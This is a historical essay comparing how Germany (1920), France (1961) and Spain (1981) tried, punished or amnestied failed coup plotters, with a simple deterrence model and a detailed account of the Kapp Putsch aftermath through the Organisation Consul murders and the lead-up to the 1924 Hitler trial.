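# How democracies punished failed coup plotters, and what followed

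## Three failed coups and the choices a government faces afterwards

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to seize control of the government. When a coup against a democracy fails, the government must decide whom to try, in which court, how harshly to punish the guilty, and whom to forgive. It must do this while relying on an army in which some soldiers sympathised with the plot and others waited to see who would win. Germany in 1920, France in 1961 and Spain in 1981 made quite different choices. Historians and political scientists compare such cases to find out whether these choices affect later coup attempts and the survival of democracy.

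### The three coups

The Kapp Putsch, or coup, began on 13 March 1920, sixteen months after a revolution had made Germany a republic. The Treaty of Versailles required the country to cut its army to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, volunteer units that the government had used against left-wing risings. Defence Minister Gustav Noske ordered one of them, Hermann Ehrhardt's naval brigade of about 5,000 men, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, he also demanded new elections and supreme command of the army. The brigade marched into Berlin, the government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. The trade unions called a general strike, senior officials refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not pay out money.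 Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up on 17 March. Both later went abroad, and Ehrhardt hid in Bavaria.

France had been fighting an independence movement in Algeria, then French territory, since 1954. President Charles de Gaulle proposed self-determination, and French voters approved his policy in a referendum in January 1961. *De Gaulle et les militaires*, a text from the Musée de l'Armée, presents the coup that followed as an attempt to defeat that policy. On the night of 21–22 April, the retired generals Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller seized Algiers with parachute regiments, and a fourth, Raoul Salan, soon joined them. De Gaulle appeared on television in uniform on the 23rd and forbade soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts refused to follow their officers into the revolt, and by the 25th it had failed. *Le putsch d'Alger* (Vaïsse, 2021) puts its length at four days and five nights.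 Challe gave himself up on 26 April and Zeller on 6 May, while Salan and Jouhaud went into hiding.

In early 1981, Spain had been a democracy for only a few years after General Franco's long dictatorship. On 23 February, in a coup attempt that Spaniards call 23-F, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led some 200 men of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, into parliament. Tejero already had a conviction for an earlier plot. His men held the deputies and ministers hostage for more than seventeen hours, and in Valencia Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. Moldes (2026), in *Tejero, Milans and Armada, the coup plotters confronted in the 23-F trial*, cites a text the plotters meant to hand out, which called for full severity against terrorists and a government "without separatist autonomies", meaning an end to Basque and Catalan self-rule. General Alfonso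 Armada, a soldier close to King Juan Carlos, came to parliament that night and proposed a government that he would lead, but Tejero rejected it. The king condemned the coup on television shortly after one in the morning, Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

Spain released 153 secret documents about 23-F in February 2026, according to *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026). Ara's *The documents of 23-F shore up the official version of the coup* notes that the files support the established account and contain practically nothing on how the civilian and military plotters organised themselves beforehand.

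### What a government can do

The government first has to settle which court will try the plotters. Ordinary courts have the best claim to impartiality, but the government must accept the judges already serving. In Germany only the Reichsgericht, the supreme court in Leipzig, could try high treason. Körner, in *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht*, describes its judges as men who had formed their idea of the state under the emperor and saw the left as the main threat to it. In a military court, the judges are officers who know the rules of command but may also know the accused. Spain started with a military court because 32 of the 33 defendants were military, and the case reached the civilian Supreme Court only on appeal. France chose a special court, which a government creates outside the ordinary courts for a particular crisis or class of defendants. Such a court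 can be fast, and the government can pick its members, though that power is also the standing objection to it.

Clemency can take the form of an amnesty or a pardon. An amnesty is a law that ends prosecution or cancels punishment for a whole class of offences or people, so it needs a majority in parliament. A pardon is an act of the executive that cancels or shortens one person's sentence. It needs no vote, and the executive can choose when to grant it. An election can create the majority that an amnesty needs. The German cabinet had demanded punishment for everyone who took part in the putsch, but three months later the cabinet's parties lost their majority. In August 1920 the new parliament passed an amnesty that left only the "authors" and "leaders" open to prosecution.

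A government can do much without a criminal court. It can purge suspected plotters and sympathisers from their posts, with or without a trial. A purge requires less proof than a conviction, so it can reach a commander who merely stayed by his telephone and waited. It does little against men like Challe and Zeller, who had already retired. For them the nearest equivalent is losing their pensions, although a court may restore a pension, as happened when Lüttwitz sued for his. A government can also disband the units that marched, which separates officers from the soldiers most likely to follow them again. The effect depends on where the soldiers go. Germany dissolved Ehrhardt's brigade in May 1920 but let most of its members join the regular army.

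Finally, parliament can change the law. Democracies generally refuse to increase penalties retroactively, so a new offence or a longer sentence applies only to later plots. The wording of the old law can still matter a great deal. At the Leipzig trial, according to Körner, defence lawyers argued that the treason paragraph protected only the imperial constitution of 1871, not the republican constitution of 1919. The court rejected this argument, but a legislature could have ruled it out beforehand by adding one sentence to the law.

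### How punishment could affect the next attempt

The most familiar reason to punish coup plotters is deterrence. Punishment discourages future attempts only through what potential plotters believe will happen to them.

Incapacitation makes it impossible for plotters to try again by taking away their liberty, command, weapons or network. Unlike deterrence, it works whatever they believe about their chances, because a colonel without a regiment cannot march on the capital. A punishment can have one effect without the other. A mild dismissal may incapacitate an officer completely without deterring anyone. A long sentence for a retired general may deter many people but leave the regiments that followed him unchanged.

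A verdict also publicly establishes what is illegal. The Spanish trial suggests that this is necessary even for an act as obviously illegal as storming a parliament. Tejero and Milans both admitted what they had done but denied that it was rebellion, and Milans called his motive patriotism. Officers who share that view need to hear from a court that the constitution has no exception for patriots, and the court undermines that message if it treats the motive as an excuse in sentencing.

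Punishment can also backfire. It can make martyrs, push sympathisers into hiding, and persuade officers with a bad conscience that they will be next. And a state can do without only so many soldiers. Ara's *If we condemn them all, we will be left without an army* (2026) states the Spanish version of this worry in its headline, and reports that most of the civil guards involved were never tried. The German republic had a more immediate reason for caution, because within weeks of the putsch it was sending the army and Freikorps units against an armed workers' rising in the Ruhr.

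### A simple deterrence condition

A small calculation helps to pin down the first of these effects. Suppose a plotter puts his chance of success at p, and success is worth G to him. If the coup fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the state punishes him with probability q, and the punishment costs him S. Count doing nothing as zero. His expected gain from trying is pG − (1 − p)qS, so the attempt pays when

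pG > (1 − p)qS

If p = 0.3, G = 10 and S = 20, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0.7 × 20 × q, or 14q. (The units are arbitrary; only the ratio of S to G matters.) The attempt is worthwhile only if q is below 3/14, about 0.21. A plotter who expects the state to punish one in ten failed conspirators will go ahead, with an expected gain of 1.6, but one who expects it to punish half of them will not, because he faces an expected loss of 4.

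The probability and severity of punishment affect the condition only through their product. Doubling S to 40 lowers the threshold to about 0.11, but a government gains nothing from the longer sentence if judges become half as willing to impose it. S must also be the punishment the plotter expects to bear, which may be much less than the court announces. Zeller received fifteen years, but a presidential decree freed him in July 1966, a little over five years after he surrendered, according to the publisher's summary of his memoir, *Journal d'un prisonnier* (Zeller 2014). An officer who had foreseen that release would have assigned S a much lower value.

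The formula leaves out a good deal, including plotters' belief in their cause. A man who thinks he is saving the nation may value the attempt even if it fails, and may regard prison as an honour. Traugott von Jagow, whom Kapp had made interior minister, told the judges in Leipzig that they could shoot him but could not convict him under a paragraph of the law, which suggests that no value of S would have deterred him.

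Plotters also misjudge p. Milans testified that he favoured occupying parliament because he thought the king supported it. He had an obvious interest in saying so at his trial, but he did withdraw his tanks when the king telephoned. Someone who wrongly puts his chances at 0.5 will go ahead at any q below 0.5, more than twice the earlier threshold. Such overconfidence makes every penalty a weaker deterrent, because the plotter does not expect to face it.

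Fear of dismissal can also push officers to act. The formula counts doing nothing as zero, but the men of March 1920 stood to lose by doing nothing. Ehrhardt was about to lose his brigade, Noske had removed Lüttwitz from his command two days before the march, and the government had obtained arrest warrants against the conspirators. Suppose a plotter will lose a post worth 5 if he stays quiet or fails, and will keep it if he wins. His gain from success is then 15 instead of 10, and the threshold for q rises from 0.21 to about 0.32. So a government that moves against suspected officers in good time may bring forward the coup it wants to prevent. This suggests taking away an officer's command before he can use it, rather than leaving him in place. In Berlin the government could not even get its warrants executed.

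The condition also describes one person deciding alone, but a coup needs many people. Each officer's estimate of p depends on how many others he expects to join. Punishing followers may therefore help deter coups even though followers don't start them, because a leader who can't count on followers has a lower p.

### The surrender problem

Plotters whose coup has failed politically may still have hostages and loaded weapons. Telecinco's *Diez anécdotas inolvidables del 23-F* reports that during the night in the Spanish parliament, Tejero had chairs piled up to burn if the lights went out, and told his men to open fire if anything brushed against them in the dark. A government in that position will concede a lot to end the standoff peacefully, and what it can offer the plotters is leniency.

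Promising plotters leniency to end one coup can weaken the deterrent to the next. If plotters learn that they can bargain away half the punishment when they are defeated, S in the example drops from 20 to 10 and the threshold for q doubles, to about 0.43. Each government may be right to make the deal in its own case, but if a country's governments always make it, officers learn that they can bear the consequences of failure.

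Spain's bargain is called the "pact of the bonnet" because the parties signed it on a Land Rover. Tejero took responsibility and negotiated for his men. Accounts differ on which ranks the deal protected. According to Telecinco, he asked that no guard below the rank of lieutenant stand trial. A press report on the later appeal, *El incidente con Gutiérrez Mellado no aumenta las penas*, says the pact also cleared the lieutenants on the ground of due obedience, the defence that a subordinate is not guilty because he followed a superior's orders. The joint chiefs of staff accepted the terms, according to another press report, *«Ríndete, papá, te han dejado solo», le dijo su hija*. A deal that spares followers but leaves leaders open to punishment probably weakens deterrence less than a general pardon, but it still weakens it, since the next leader can promise his men the same protection.

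In Berlin the coup's leaders themselves stood to benefit. Körner writes that representatives of two right-wing parties made it easier for Kapp and Lüttwitz to resign by promising to work for early elections and an amnesty.

Going back on a promise of leniency restores some deterrence, but it also gives the next plotter who takes hostages a reason to distrust any written offer. In Spain, the Supreme Court convicted the lieutenants whom the military court had acquitted, despite the pact that had promised them leniency. Plotters who expect no mercy, on the other hand, may go into hiding and keep fighting. This may be why Salan and Jouhaud did so, although both were so committed to French Algeria that they might have done it anyway.

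### Why the sequence does not prove the cause

The three cases are weak evidence about the effect of punishment, because governments do not choose leniency at random. One government was lenient and more violence followed, while another was severe and the army stayed in barracks. But governments are lenient where the plotters still have powerful friends, and those friends can shelter, finance or join the next conspiracy. Körner suspects that Jagow got off lightly partly because his brother was a serving general. If the German army was strong enough to protect the plotters from the courts, it was also strong enough to trouble the republic whatever the courts did. Leniency and later violence would then both result from the government's weakness, and a harsher sentence might have changed little even if someone had been able to impose it.

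The bias can also run in the opposite direction and make leniency look wiser than it was. A government that forgives plotters because the danger has passed will see few new coups anyway. Ara reports that part of the Spanish establishment defended the later pardons and early releases by arguing that democracy was now secure and that it was time to lower the tension.

A grievance may also outlast any punishment. The officers of 1920 hated the republic and the peace treaty before they marched, and no verdict in Leipzig could alter the treaty. The order of events is even clearer in Algeria, where bombers were at work in Algiers before the generals struck, according to a report from the city published by Dodis, the edition of Swiss diplomatic documents. The report adds that the coup gave the bombers a free hand, and that "counter-terrorists" were released from detention to the cheers of thousands.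 The terrorism that continued into 1962 therefore cannot simply be a reaction to the generals' punishment, because some of it came before the coup. Severe punishment also cannot fully explain the later calm, since Algeria became independent in July 1962 and the plotters' cause was lost.

Three countries are too few to separate these explanations by counting cases, especially as each government used several measures at once. Tracing individual plotters is more informative. If a man whom the courts released joins the next plot, a longer sentence would at least have kept him out of it. If the next plotters had no connection to the first group, incapacitation explains little, and one has to ask what they had concluded from their predecessors' fate.

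## Germany after March 1920: an amnesty, one conviction and a wave of murders

### The promise and the amnesty

On 13 March 1920, the day Ehrhardt's brigade took Berlin, Chancellor Gustav Bauer reported the plotters to the prosecutors in Leipzig for high treason. Four days later, politicians from two right-wing parties persuaded Kapp and Lüttwitz to resign by promising to work for an amnesty. The government may have made promises too. The Reichstagsprotokolle, the minutes of the German parliament, list a 1924 debate about promises that Eugen Schiffer, justice minister in March 1920, had made concerning an amnesty for the leaders.

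The Berlin police let the leaders leave. Kapp flew to Sweden and Lüttwitz fled to Hungary. The government acted against some who stayed. A Reuter telegram of 29 March, printed in the Evening Post's *PROCEEDINGS AGAINST KAPP'S MEN* (1920), reports the arrest of Kapp's state secretary Falkenhausen and the naval officer Levetzow, and the dismissal of several senior officers. Two and a half years later both men were free, according to Emil Julius Gumbel's *Vier Jahre Politischer Mord* (Four Years of Political Murder, 1922). Gumbel, a statistician and pacifist, was not a neutral observer, because he wanted to shame the courts into acting. But he collected more information about the putschists' later fate than anyone else at the time.

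Parliament passed the amnesty on 4 August 1920, less than five months after the putsch. The entry *Amnestie* in the Reichstagsprotokolle shows that both extremes had wanted a broader one. Georg Ledebour, an Independent Social Democrat, and Oskar Hergt, leader of the nationalist DNVP, each proposed to amnesty all political offences against the Reich, the German central state, but parliament rejected both motions. The Social Democrat Hermann Müller wanted a law based on the Bielefeld agreement of 24 March 1920, in which the government had offered immunity to armed workers in the Ruhr if they gave up their weapons. The bill that passed came from parties of the centre and the moderate right, and Schiffer was one of its sponsors. It covered people who had broken the law while resisting the putsch and those who had joined it, but not the "originators and leaders".

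The law defined neither word. According to Gumbel, the courts decided that most of Kapp's generals and ministers had not been leaders, which left the Reichsgericht with nine. Gumbel doubted that nine men could have controlled most of a country for eight days. When workers stood trial over the unrest that followed the putsch, he says, judges classed even some ordinary party officials as leaders and so denied them the amnesty.

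### The trial in Leipzig

The prosecutors separated the fugitives' case from the rest and charged three men they could reach. Jagow, Kapp's interior minister, was a former police president of Berlin. Konrad von Wangenheim, a former head of the farmers' league, was Kapp's choice for the agriculture ministry. Georg Wilhelm Schiele, a physician, had advised Kapp on economics. The trial began on 7 December 1921, almost 21 months after the putsch, and ended on 21 December.

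Körner describes the prosecution and defence discussing points of law almost as colleagues. The prosecution had investigated what happened in Berlin's government quarter, but not the National Union, the association in which Kapp and General Erich Ludendorff had worked towards overthrowing the republic. The defence had no reason to ask about it. Ludendorff, who had directed Germany's war effort, appeared only as a witness. He had met the brigade at the Brandenburg Gate on the morning of the putsch and later claimed he had been out for a walk. Gumbel lists him as present at every meeting of Kapp's cabinet. Reuter's correspondent, in the Thames Star's *A FIASCO* (1921), called the trial a "skinsaving competition" among witnesses who were afraid of incriminating themselves.

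The defence lawyers argued that the treason law protected only the old imperial constitution. The judges disagreed, because a successful revolution puts the state on a new foundation and the law then protects the new state automatically. The lawyers also pleaded self-defence, arguing that the putschists had only wanted to force the elections that Germans were owed. The National Assembly, elected in early 1919 to write a constitution, had finished that work in August 1919 but was still acting as parliament. It had also chosen the president, Friedrich Ebert, although the constitution provided for a popular vote. The court replied that the goal of forcing elections could not justify a military coup, because under German law the end does not justify the means.

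In their remaining argument, about the amnesty, the lawyers said that none of the three defendants could be an originator, because all had joined after Kapp and Lüttwitz had completed the overthrow. They said Wangenheim and Schiele could not be leaders either, because they had only declared themselves willing to take office. The court accepted this for Wangenheim and Schiele, whose part it considered minor, and closed their cases under the amnesty. Reuter reported this as an acquittal, but the court had not cleared them of wrongdoing.

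Jagow had taken office and issued orders, so the same argument was much weaker for him. He also undermined his lawyers, who claimed that he had defended the constitution, by invoking "the right of 9 November 1918", the same right to make a revolution that the republic's founders had used. Under the court's theory of revolution, the answer to this was that the 1918 revolution had created new law because it had succeeded, and Kapp's had failed.

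The court convicted Jagow of high treason but found mitigating circumstances because he had acted out of patriotism. It could therefore impose the minimum sentence of five years of fortress confinement, a mild and honourable form of imprisonment that German law reserved mainly for political offenders. Nearly every right-wing putschist could claim to be a patriot, so treating patriotism as mitigation lets judges give the minimum sentence to almost anyone whose politics they share. A Munich court gave Hitler and his co-defendants credit for the same motive in 1924, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *April 1924*.

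Sources disagree on whether Jagow served any of his sentence. Körner writes that he never had to begin it, on health grounds, and later benefited from an amnesty. According to German History in Documents and Images, he left prison "after a few years". Neither account cites a prison record. Gumbel's list of October 1922 slightly supports the second. Gumbel gives Jagow's fate simply as five years' fortress, but he describes most of Kapp's other ministers as free and notes early releases and suspended sentences where he knew of them. He was looking for examples of leniency, and a convicted traitor living at home ten months after the verdict would have been his best one. So Jagow probably spent some time in a fortress. He cannot have stayed there much beyond the summer of 1925, when parliament passed a general amnesty that, according to Time, covered treason committed between November 1918 and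 December 1924.

### What happened to the leaders

Kapp came back from Sweden in 1922 and gave himself up. Gumbel thought Jagow's trial had convinced Kapp that he would receive little or no punishment. Körner thinks the trial hurt Kapp's pride, because it made the putsch look amateurish and presented it as a defence of the constitution. During the trial Kapp had contradicted that account in a newspaper article, saying he had wanted to remove a "Jewish regime". He died of cancer on 13 June 1922, before the prosecutors had charged him. Körner says he died in custody, but Gumbel, writing four months later, says the authorities had released him for an operation.

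Lüttwitz returned after about two years and nobody prosecuted him. In February 1922 a deputy asked about his pension claim, and the government answered that it did not yet have the files. Lüttwitz and Jagow both later won their pensions in court. The government discharged Ehrhardt with his full legal pension and only afterwards issued a warrant for his arrest. Gumbel also cites a memoir by one of Ehrhardt's men, according to which the Kapp government had promised the brigade extra pay during the putsch and a bonus of 50 marks a head for overthrowing Ebert's government, and Ebert's government paid them the money.

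An officer considering another coup in 1922 could see that one man had received the minimum sentence, and that the general who started the putsch was asking the state for a pension.

### Where the figure of 705 cases comes from

The Justice Ministry is often said to have counted 705 criminal cases from the putsch, of which only one ended in punishment. The figure comes from a statement by the justice minister to parliament dated 21 May 1921, which Gumbel reprints:

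| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Amnestied | 412 |
| Proceedings dropped | 176 |
| Ended by death or for other reasons | 109 |
| Not yet settled | 7 |
| Punished | 1 |

Jagow was convicted seven months after the original statement, so if the last row refers to him, it cannot have been part of that statement. In September 1921 Communist deputies, citing an earlier edition of Gumbel's work, said in a parliamentary question that no member of the Kapp government had yet been punished. Gumbel published the table in October 1922 and names Jagow as the only Kapp supporter to be sentenced. He probably moved one case from "not yet settled" to "punished" and kept the old date.

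With that correction, the table shows that the amnesty ended 412 cases, or 58 per cent. The authorities dropped another quarter of the cases without it, so a harsher law would still have allowed prosecutors and judges a good deal of leniency.

The 705 cases are also easy to confuse with the 775 officers whose conduct an official committee reviewed. Gumbel's statement that none of the 775 suffered punishment is true only of criminal punishment. The committee closed 486 cases without action, put 91 officers on leave, transferred 57, suspended or removed 48 from duty, disciplined 13 and retired six. Another 74 were still awaiting a decision. Even if none of the officers on leave returned, this purge removed fewer than one in five from service.

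### How the state treated the left

German courts could be quick and severe when they wanted to be. In April 1919 revolutionaries in Munich declared a council republic, governed by workers' and soldiers' councils. Troops crushed it in early May. Bavaria tried the republic's supporters in special courts that allowed neither appeal nor retrial. According to an official statement that Gumbel quotes, these courts convicted 2,209 people.

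Gumbel also listed individuals by name. The council republic's supporters on his lists received a total of 616 years of confinement, against five years for Kapp's supporters. More than 87 of those 616 years come from a single entry, which covers 70 soldiers who stormed the town of Rosenheim. The council republic had also held power for weeks, and its men had murdered hostages, but many people on the lists had done nothing of the kind. A nurse who had acted as a negotiator received fifteen months, as did a secretary in the war ministry. Of the nineteen people Gumbel lists in Kapp's civilian government, including his press officers, only Jagow received a sentence.

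The amnesty of August 1920 did not help the Bavarian prisoners. It covered only offences against the Reich, and the courts treated the council republic as an offence against Bavaria alone, even though the republic had broken off relations with the Reich. Deputies raised the problem during the debate on the amnesty, but parliament kept the restriction.

A similar difference appeared in the weeks after the putsch. On 19 March 1920, two days after Kapp gave up, President Ebert issued a decree setting up extraordinary courts-martial. Gumbel notes that the government used them against the left-wing unrest that had grown out of resistance to the putsch, not against the putschists. Soldiers who killed workers in these weeks also had little to fear. On 25 March, volunteers under a Lieutenant Göbel shot fourteen prisoners, by Gumbel's count, supposedly while the prisoners were trying to escape. The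 courts acquitted Göbel and his men.

### How Gumbel counted political murders

Gumbel's best-known figures are 354 political murders by the right and 22 by the left between November 1918 and the summer of 1922. He counted only deliberate, illegal killings of Germans by other Germans for reasons of domestic politics, and only when he knew the victim's name. He left out street fighting, lynching by anonymous crowds, every case in which the killers claimed that a crowd had attacked them and, with a few exceptions, executions that followed a court-martial. His evidence came from court files, witnesses, lawyers, relatives and newspapers. For trials he relied mainly on the right-wing press, presumably to avoid being accused of using friendly reports. He says he applied his rules more strictly to murders by the right than to murders by the left.

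| | By the left | By the right |
|---|---|---|
| Murders | 22 | 354 |
| Entirely unpunished | 4 | 326 |
| Convictions | 38 | 24 |
| Executions | 10 | 0 |
| Life sentences | 3 | 1 |
| Other confinement | 248 years 9 months | 90 years 2 months |

Leaving life sentences aside, this comes to about eleven years of confinement per murder on one side and three months on the other.

Gumbel published an earlier version in 1921 and expected the state either to punish the murderers or to punish him for libel, but it did neither. Gustav Radbruch, a legal scholar, handed the booklet to the justice minister in parliament. He soon became justice minister himself and asked the German states to report on each case. Gumbel says Radbruch later showed him drafts of an official report that confirmed everything in the book. This is Gumbel's own account of a private meeting, but no official had publicly challenged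 his figures. Gumbel admitted he might have missed some proceedings, but he believed his list of punishments was complete.

Two features of the table limit what it can show about the putsch. "The right" includes government troops, who did much of the killing in Munich in May 1919 under a cabinet led by Social Democrats. Most of the murders also came too early to be a result of the amnesty. By Gumbel's dates, only 24 of the 354 happened after August 1920. Seventeen of these fell in the last six days of March 1921, when the state was putting down a Communist rising in central Germany, which leaves seven. The "wave of murders" after the amnesty was therefore small compared with what had gone before, but the victims now included some of the best-known politicians in the country.

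### Organisation Consul

After losing his brigade, Ehrhardt gathered his officers in Munich into a secret society, Organisation Consul, named after one of his aliases, Consul Eichmann. The society used a timber company as cover. It collected weapons, kept lists of enemies and, in its rules, threatened traitors with death. The Munich authorities knew where he was. Gumbel writes that Franz Schweyer, a senior Bavarian official, admitted to a committee of the state parliament in September 1921 that Ehrhardt had been able to negotiate with the city's police president, Ernst Pöhner, about housing groups of his men.

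On 26 August 1921 Heinrich Schulz and Heinrich Tillessen shot Matthias Erzberger while he was walking in the Black Forest. Erzberger, a former finance minister, had signed the armistice in 1918. Schulz and Tillessen belonged to Organisation Consul and had served in Ehrhardt's brigade. They fled abroad through Munich. Manfred von Killinger, another veteran of the brigade, stood trial in 1922 for helping them, and the jury acquitted him.

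On 24 June 1922, Erwin Kern and Hermann Fischer murdered Walther Rathenau, the foreign minister and one of the most prominent Jews in German public life. They overtook his car in Berlin, shot him and threw a hand grenade. Kern had also been an officer in the brigade. Three weeks later, police found the two men in a castle in central Germany, where Kern died and Fischer killed himself. This time the accomplices went to prison. Ernst Werner Techow, who had driven the car, received fifteen years, and nine others received between two months and eight years. The sentences add up to about 42 and a half years, nearly half of all the confinement that Gumbel found for 354 murders by the right.

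### The Law for the Protection of the Republic

Punishments after Rathenau's murder were severe partly because of a new court. The Law for the Protection of the Republic, dated 21 July 1922, made it a serious crime to belong to a group that planned to murder members of the government. It set penalties for insulting the republic or its flag, and it allowed the authorities to ban associations, meetings and newspapers. It also created a State Court for the Protection of the Republic, with three judges from the Reichsgericht and six other members whom the president appointed. The new court addressed the government's reliance on judges from the empire, which had weakened the Leipzig trial. It was also a special court, and Gumbel had criticised the special courts in Bavaria for their lack of safeguards.

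On the same day, parliament passed another amnesty for political offences. Many of its supporters wanted to help workers whom the special courts had convicted after the rising of March 1921. The Reichstagsprotokolle record repeated complaints in these years that successive amnesties were undermining the authority of the state. According to Körner, Ludwig Ebermayer, who had led the prosecution of Jagow, later thought that the regular amnesties had weakened the deterrent effect of the criminal law, and he blamed parliament for not having defined "originator" and "leader" in 1920.

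The new law's effect depended on the people who applied it. Bavaria refused to accept it and issued its own decree, and the dispute ended with a separate panel of the State Court for southern Germany. Some ordinary judges read the provisions on insults narrowly and decided that a phrase such as "Jews' republic" did not necessarily insult the constitutional form of the state. In 1924 the State Court tried members of Organisation Consul, but it treated the group as an illegal secret society rather than a murder organisation, and the convicted men received sentences of months. Historians generally find that the courts used the law more readily against Communists than against the right. The law worked well in the Rathenau case, when the public was outraged and the killers had no defenders in government, but much less well once that pressure had eased.

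### Why leniency looked prudent

The government's strongest reason for leniency was its dependence on the army. Brecht (1966) recalled in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* that Defence Minister Noske asked his generals on the night before the putsch to act against Ehrhardt's brigade, and all but one advised against it. General Hans von Seeckt explained that the German army does not shoot at the German army. Afterwards Noske lost his post because the trade unions blamed him for tolerating reactionary officers, and Seeckt became head of the army command. The government could hardly put hundreds of officers on trial when it had to promote a general who had refused to defend it and also needed the army in the Ruhr.

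There was also a case for leniency as a way to restore calm. The amnesty benefited both sides, including workers who had broken the law while defending the republic. It spared the courts hundreds of trials of junior soldiers who could say they had followed orders. Körner reports that the government and the prosecutors kept the trial small because they wanted it to calm the country.

These reasons explain leniency towards followers better than leniency towards commanders. The Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 4,000 officers, so the government had to dismiss thousands. It could have dismissed the 540 army officers on the committee's list first and still kept as many officers as the treaty allowed. Seeckt and his staff, who decided which officers stayed, were probably unwilling to do this. If so, the government still depended on the army, but because it needed its leaders' cooperation,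 not because Germany could not spare the men. The state also paid Ehrhardt a pension, which was not necessary to calm the army.

### What leniency caused and what it did not

The clearest effect of leniency was that Ehrhardt's network stayed free. The minimum sentence for high treason was five years, even with mitigating circumstances, so a brigade officer convicted as a principal in 1920 should still have been in a fortress when Erzberger and Rathenau were murdered. Schulz, Tillessen and Kern were free to join a new conspiracy under their old commander. Organisation Consul drew on people who already knew and trusted each other, so it would have been much harder to build if the state had locked up or scattered the brigade's officers, although other men might have taken their place.

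The amnesty was only partly responsible for this. It covered junior officers, but Ehrhardt counted as a leader and remained wanted throughout. He was free because the Munich police protected him. Without control of Bavaria, a stricter amnesty would have led to more arrest warrants but perhaps not many more prisoners.

The murders also had motives that leniency after the putsch did not create and a long sentence for Kapp would not have removed. The right already hated Erzberger for the armistice and for his willingness to carry out the peace treaty. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *March 1920*, the right saw him as a "November criminal", and he resigned as finance minister on 12 March 1920, the day before the putsch, after a damaging libel case against a nationalist politician. Rathenau's killers hated him because he was a Jew and a minister who negotiated with Germany's former enemies.

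The expectation of impunity also predated the amnesty. Officers had murdered the Communist leaders Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg in January 1919. According to Gumbel, a captain helped to obtain a passport for one of the accused, Lieutenant Kurt Vogel, before the trial began. The military court sentenced Vogel to two years and four months. Three days later another officer got him out of prison, and he escaped to the Netherlands. Men who had watched this already had reason to expect leniency from the courts before 1920. The amnesty may have confirmed their belief and extended it from murder to treason, but it is hard to say how much difference that made.

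The general strike probably did more than the courts to cause the shift from coups to assassinations. The putsch had shown that a brigade could take Berlin and still be unable to govern it. Some of the later conspirators apparently hoped that a murder would provoke a left-wing uprising, and that once the army had crushed it, a right-wing government could take over with the army already on its side. If so, they had learned from the putsch how to plan better, and the mild punishment mattered only because it left them free to try again.

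The events after June 1922 are some evidence that severity helped. The police hunted the killers, the State Court punished their helpers, the authorities banned Organisation Consul, and no other Reich minister was assassinated before 1933. But all of this happened at once, and the murder had also turned much of the public against the conspirators, so the sentences cannot be the whole explanation. The police finally arrested Ehrhardt in November 1922. He escaped in July 1923, before the court could try him for the putsch, and by that autumn he was back in Bavaria leading armed men.

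## Munich 1924: the trial of Hitler and Ludendorff

In the autumn of 1923 Ehrhardt's men were one of several private armies in Bavaria. Adolf Hitler, leader of the National Socialist party (NSDAP), had another. On the evening of 8 November he and his armed followers broke into a political meeting in a Munich beer hall, where he declared the national government deposed. The next day he and General Ludendorff marched into the city centre with about 2,000 people, and the Bavarian State Police stopped them in an exchange of fire. Ziegler, in *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923*, counts 20 dead: 15 putschists, four policemen and a bystander. The legal historian Arnd Koch, in *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)*, counts 13 dead putschists.

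### What connected Munich with the Kapp Putsch

Kapp's coup collapsed in Berlin in March 1920, but it helped bring down the government in Munich. *Unpolitische Politiker?* (Hinterberger 2016) reconstructs the night of 13–14 March. General Möhl, the army commander in Bavaria, wanted the Social Democratic premier, Johannes Hoffmann, to hand executive power to the army. Early on the 14th, a delegation urged Möhl to insist, warning that otherwise nobody could control the troops and the militias. Its members included Gustav von Kahr, a senior official, Ernst Pöhner, Munich's police president, and Hermann Kriebel, chief of staff of a large citizens' militia. Hoffmann's cabinet gave Möhl the powers he wanted, but only for the Munich area. Hoffmann alone opposed the decision, and he resigned. Kahr replaced him on 16 March, and the Social Democrats stayed in opposition in Bavaria for the rest of the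 Weimar Republic.

Hinterberger points out that nobody in the delegation demanded Hoffmann's resignation and that he gave up in an ordinary cabinet meeting. But armed soldiers were standing outside the government building, and one of Hoffmann's biographers calls the episode a cold coup d'état. In May 1920 Kahr promised the Bavarian parliament that any crimes connected with Kapp's putsch would be fully investigated, whoever had committed them, but parliament never got a satisfactory account.

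Schmalzl writes in *Demokratie im Abwehrmodus. Bayern 1923* that Bavaria under Kahr and his successors sheltered Kapp's men and right-wing assassins, and that Hitler built on their networks. Ludendorff had lived in Upper Bavaria since 1920. Hitler also had friends in the Munich police, including Pöhner and Wilhelm Frick, who ran its political department.

Ludendorff, Pöhner and Kriebel were all defendants in 1924. If the authorities had prosecuted Ludendorff for his part in the Kapp Putsch of 1920, Hitler might have had to do without his most famous ally. Harsher treatment of the putschists seems less likely to have reached Pöhner and Kriebel, who had advised a general to demand powers that a lawful cabinet then granted. Nobody was trying to prosecute them, so a narrower amnesty in August 1920 would have made no difference to them.

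### Why Bavaria kept the case

High treason cases were normally tried in Leipzig. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)*, the national government wanted the new State Court for the Protection of the Republic to hear the case, but Bavaria insisted on trying the men itself and got its way. The national government had little leverage, because Bavaria held the prisoners and had already stopped enforcing the law that created the State Court.

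Bavaria's leaders had good reason to keep the case in Bavaria. In September 1923 the Bavarian government had made Kahr general state commissioner, with almost dictatorial powers. He worked with Otto von Lossow, the army commander in Bavaria, and Hans von Seißer, the head of the State Police. When Berlin dismissed Lossow, Kahr kept him in command and claimed the troops for Bavaria. Kahr was gathering the nationalist leagues behind a plan to install a new national government with emergency powers, though Ziegler writes that he did not want a coup against Berlin. His plan was close enough to what Hitler wanted that an outside prosecutor would have asked how far the two overlapped.

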